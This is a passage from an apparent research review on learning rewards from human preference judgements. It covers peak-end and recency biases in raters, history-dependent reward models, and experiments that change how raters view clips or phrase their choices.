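The function δ updates the record h at each step, and R gives the reward. In the key-and-treasure task, h needs to record only whether the agent has fetched the key. The program learns δ and R from labelled runs, without anyone specifying what h should record.

The agent then receives the learned hidden state along with the ordinary state. Otherwise, the same position would sometimes be rewarded and sometimes not, and the agent would have no information to explain the difference. Kim and colleagues normally give their agents no such information. When they added the previous step's predicted reward to the agent's input, the average maze score fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suggest this happened because the training algorithm was tuned for ordinary states.

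Early and colleagues tested their approach on five tasks. The first four take place on a plane, and their recorded state includes only the agent's position.

| Task | What the recorded state leaves out |
|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps, then pays 1 per step |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides from side to side |
| Key | The treasure pays only if the agent has fetched the key |
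| Charger | The treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent charging |
| Lunar Lander | After 50 steps on the landing pad, the craft should take off again and hover |

On the key task, a network without memory predicted the total reward of a run with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the memory design that did best overall. Agents trained with that design came closest to the performance of agents that had the true rewards and hidden states, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Only this design reliably taught the craft to hover on Lunar Lander.

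A program, rather than a person, labelled each run with its exact total reward, which is much more informative than a choice between two clips. Early and colleagues also swapped some labels between runs. In nearly all their tests, they had to swap at least 30% before the best design did as badly as the memoryless network did with correct labels. But random swaps don't resemble a consistent preference for good endings. The experiments show that the method can recover a history-dependent reward from good labels, but they don't show whether human verdicts contain one.

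A hidden state can also represent a rater's bias. Suppose a rater with recency weighting keeps a fading total that starts at zero:

h_{t+1} = γ h_t + r_t

The last value of h is the rater's score for the clip. It is also the sum of all the changes in h along the way, so a program can reproduce the score by giving each step a reward of

h_{t+1} − h_t = r_t − (1 − γ) h_t

With γ = 0.9, each step contributes its true reward minus a tenth of the total so far. For a peak–end rater, the hidden state must hold two numbers, the most extreme reward so far and the latest reward.

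Early and colleagues suggest that a holiday-planning program could learn from star ratings that customers follow the peak–end rule, and then spend more of the budget on the key moments.

### A rise and a fall before people step in

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested a hypothesis from the peak–end rule on people's corrections of a robot. Wang analysed 876 corrections made by 120 people, who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could stop it and show it a better movement.

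Wang compared two accounts of how people's opinion of the robot changes before they intervene. In one, the robot's behaviour seems worse at every step. In the other, called *peak-and-drop*, it seems steadily better up to a peak and then gets worse. Each account implies a preference between any two neighbouring moments, so a program can fit a value function to those preferences much as it would to choices between clips. Nobody recorded when the peaks occurred, so for peak-and-drop the program alternated between estimating the peaks and refitting the values.

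Wang then used the fitted values to infer the task's goal and predict how soon a person would step in. Lower numbers are better in both rows.

| Test | Steady decline | Peak-and-drop |
|---|---|---|
| Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | 0.159 | 0.239 |
| Error in predicting when people step in | 0.94 seconds | 1.11 seconds |

Steady decline did better on both tests, though the 95% confidence intervals for the first overlap slightly.

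This is only weak evidence against the peak–end rule, which describes people's overall verdict on a finished episode and doesn't predict that their opinion will rise before it falls. The peak-and-drop model also required the peak to come at least a fifth of the way from the start to the intervention, so it couldn't describe an arm that went wrong immediately. Wang's data are still useful because corrections, unlike choices between two clips, show when someone's judgement changed.

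### Separating a rater's bias from a reward that depends on history

A model can predict a rater's choices perfectly without showing what the agent should maximise, because the rater may be biased or the task may really depend on what happened earlier. Early and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state is in the rater's mind or in the world. They leave open whether an agent should maximise a reward that includes the bias.

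In the first worked example, a peak–end rater scores the steady clip A (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) at 3 and the uneven clip B (0, 0, 8, 1, 4) at 6. Preference Transformer could match these scores in at least two ways.

In the first, r̂ equals the true reward, and the weights are ½ on the peak and ½ on the last step.

In the second, all five weights are equal, and r̂ depends on history. After each step of clip B, the average of the peak so far and the latest reward is 0, 0, 8, 4.5 and 6, so it changes by 0, 0, +8, −3.5 and +1.5. If r̂ at each step is five times the change, its average over the clip is 6, as required.

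| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rewards in clip A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned rewards in clip B | 0, 0, 8, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 40, −17.5, 7.5 |
| Predicted scores for A and B | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| Total reward to the agent for A and B | 15 and 13 | 15 and 30 |

Both versions predict the same choices between any two clips of this length, so more of these comparisons wouldn't distinguish them. But the agent's reward is r̂ without the weights, so the agent would prefer A under the first version and B under the second. Whether the rater's bias reaches the agent therefore depends on which version the network learns. Early and colleagues' model has no separate weights, so if it fits a biased rater's scores exactly, the agent will always learn to optimise for the biased scores.

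Removing the rater's weights to correct for bias isn't always right. If a robot is carrying an egg and only the greatest force matters, dropping the weights would discard something the rater correctly understood about the task.

Designers can separate recency weighting from the rewards more easily if they assume that a moment's value doesn't depend on history and that its weight depends only on its position. Moving a good moment from the first step to the last then changes its weight in the score from w_1 to w_H, so designers can work out the ratio of the weights from the rater's choices and train the agent on the rewards alone. This approach doesn't work for peaks, because giving the best moments extra weight can produce the same rankings as adding up exaggerated rewards.

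Designers therefore need other kinds of data. The table lists four possibilities and what each would probably show.

| Extra data | If the rater's weighting is biased | If the reward depends on history |
|---|---|---|
| Raters see what came before but judge only the next step | The step's value stays the same | The step's value changes with the history |
| Raters see the same clips with pauses or replays | Choices move towards the sum | Choices stay the same |
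| The same raters compare sequences with known totals, such as coins | Uneven weights appear there too | The weights are roughly equal |
| Raters see a step-by-step breakdown and choose again | Many change their minds | Most keep their choice |

Each test has a weakness. In the first, raters may judge the next step by contrast with what came before. In the second, replays may not remove a bias towards conspicuous moments. The third assumes that people weight coins and robots alike. In the fourth, a breakdown that looks authoritative may push raters towards the sum even when the sum is the wrong standard. Agreement between several tests would be more convincing than any one result.

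To model the weight raters give to peaks, designers also need an independent measure of how much each step is worth, like the bids for single coins in the coin experiment. For a robot, this measure might be a physical quantity such as distance or force.

### Replaying clips and changing their length

If changing how raters watch clips makes their answers closer to sums, the ordinary reward-learning program can use those answers without being modified.

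Bewley and Lecue showed people short videos side by side, looped them endlessly and set no time limit. They hoped this would partly reduce the peak–end effect, because raters could review every part of a clip many times. Repeated viewing should help with forgetting but seems less likely to reduce the influence of peaks, since a fall is still the most noticeable part of a clip on the fifth viewing.

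Bewley and Lecue didn't compare looped videos with videos that played once, so they can't say how much looping helped. Looping evidently didn't make people answer as if they were adding up the reward. With the same recordings, answers from 62 people produced good behaviour on two of four tasks, while answers from a program that added up the true reward produced good or nearly good behaviour on all four. Bewley and Lecue suspect the learning program confused good behaviour with whatever usually accompanied it, which could happen without any peak–end effect.

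An experiment could test looping by randomly assigning raters to see clips once or in a loop. The two clips in each pair should have equal totals and peaks but different endings. If raters choose the clip with the better ending 60% of the time after one viewing and 50% of the time with looping, about 390 independent answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Shorter clips give raters less time to forget. Kim and colleagues used three-second clips. At the average rate of forgetting in the coin experiment, the first moment of a clip that long has 78% of the weight of the last. But shortening a clip does little to reduce the effect of peaks, and it can remove context. A rater who sees an agent arrive at the treasure may not know whether it fetched the key before the clip began.

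Designers could supply missing context by playing the earlier part as an introduction and asking raters to judge only what follows. They could also divide a long clip into short parts, have people compare the parts, and have the program add up the results. Dividing clips would require many more answers from raters. I know of no clip-comparison study that has tested either method.

When raters watch a whole run to its actual end, they don't have to guess what happens next, so such guesses can't explain a preference for good endings. However, raters have more time to forget the beginning, and more of their recency weighting may pass into the learned reward.

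### Displays that add to the video

Bewley and Lecue expect the peak–end rule to matter more for videos than for static displays such as line plots. This fits Liersch and McKenzie's finding that bar charts eliminated duration neglect. A graph of the robot's speed or grip force under the video would let raters see the whole clip at once. But a graph can show only what a computer can measure, and designers who knew exactly how those measurements combined into good performance could write the reward function themselves.

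A display can also mark events that raters might miss, such as a light collision or a slipping foot, or show continuously whether an agent is carrying the key. But marks attract attention, as the red numbers did in the experiment by Kunar and colleagues, so a display that marks only collisions might make raters weigh collisions too heavily. Marking good and bad events in the same style in both clips should reduce this risk, but that would need testing.

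Kim and colleagues made demonstration videos in which the border gets brighter when the learned importance weight is high. Such a border would help a designer inspect the model, but raters shouldn't see it while comparing clips. It would direct their attention to moments the model already weights heavily, and their answers might then appear to confirm the weights.

### Showing raters the total, training them and rewording the question

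*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports five experiments on a delivery game like the one in the study by Knox and colleagues. Participants first learned how the game's rewards worked. The researchers then tried to make participants' choices follow either the summed reward or regret, and compared them with a control group's choices. In the table, "Yes" means that the change led to a statistically significant improvement in how well the target model predicted choices.

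| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to the sum? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's sum or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly (p < 0.05) | No |
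| Reworded the question in a game with random outcomes | 10 | Not tested | No |

In the first experiment, the researchers showed the numbers without telling participants to use them. This worked, but it requires knowing the true reward, which reward learning is supposed to discover. The experiment therefore tests whether raters can change how they judge, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

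Training is more practical. Participants saw a worked example, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs. The researchers also taught people in the delivery game and tested them in a different game with a spaceship. Those who had learned to add up still did so more than the control group, but those who had learned to calculate regret showed no improvement. The regret group also reported more difficulty focusing, and the researchers suspect the calculation tired them out.

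Regret's predictions also had less room to improve. In the spaceship game, regret predicted the untrained group's choices better than the sum predicted the choices of people trained to add up. This fits the view that people naturally consider where a clip leads.

Rewording the question is the easiest change. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made choices follow the sum of rewards in the clip slightly more closely, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In the game with random outcomes, where the vehicle could enter a tunnel and come out somewhere unpredictable, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider both the rewards in the clip and the position at its end. It had no significant effect on that, but it did make choices follow regret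 more closely. Designers therefore need to test how a question affects choices rather than infer it from the wording.

The learned rewards usually improved too, leading to near-optimal behaviour more often. The clearest exception was people trained to add up rewards in the original game, whose answers produced worse learned rewards than the control group's. The researchers say this is because sums over clips can't always determine a reward function with the right best policy. So getting raters to follow the model doesn't guarantee a good learned reward if the model leaves too much undetermined.

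The groups were very small in every experiment except the first. The significance tests treated each answer as a separate observation, but 50 answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of 50 people. The p-values therefore make the results look more certain than they are.

None of these experiments measured whether participants gave extra weight to peaks or endings. Someone who follows a displayed total exactly can't also favour good endings, so displaying the total should reduce such effects. Training people to add up might reduce them too. But the choices could also have moved towards the sum because people stopped looking ahead. The researchers have published the answers, so someone could estimate how much the sum, the peak and the last reward each influenced choices in each group. If training reduces peak and end effects, the peak and the last reward should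 have less influence in the trained group.

Similarly, neither Kim and colleagues nor Early and colleagues tested their models of raters' weighting on raters known to favour peaks or endings. Simulated raters would be enough for a first test.

Hands and Avons found that the recency effect disappeared when television viewers rated the picture continuously, which is still the best direct evidence that a change in viewing can remove the effect. Reward-learning raters could move a slider while each clip plays, although they would have to watch the clips one at a time. The program could also add up the slider values from each moment and compare the totals with the rater's overall choice.
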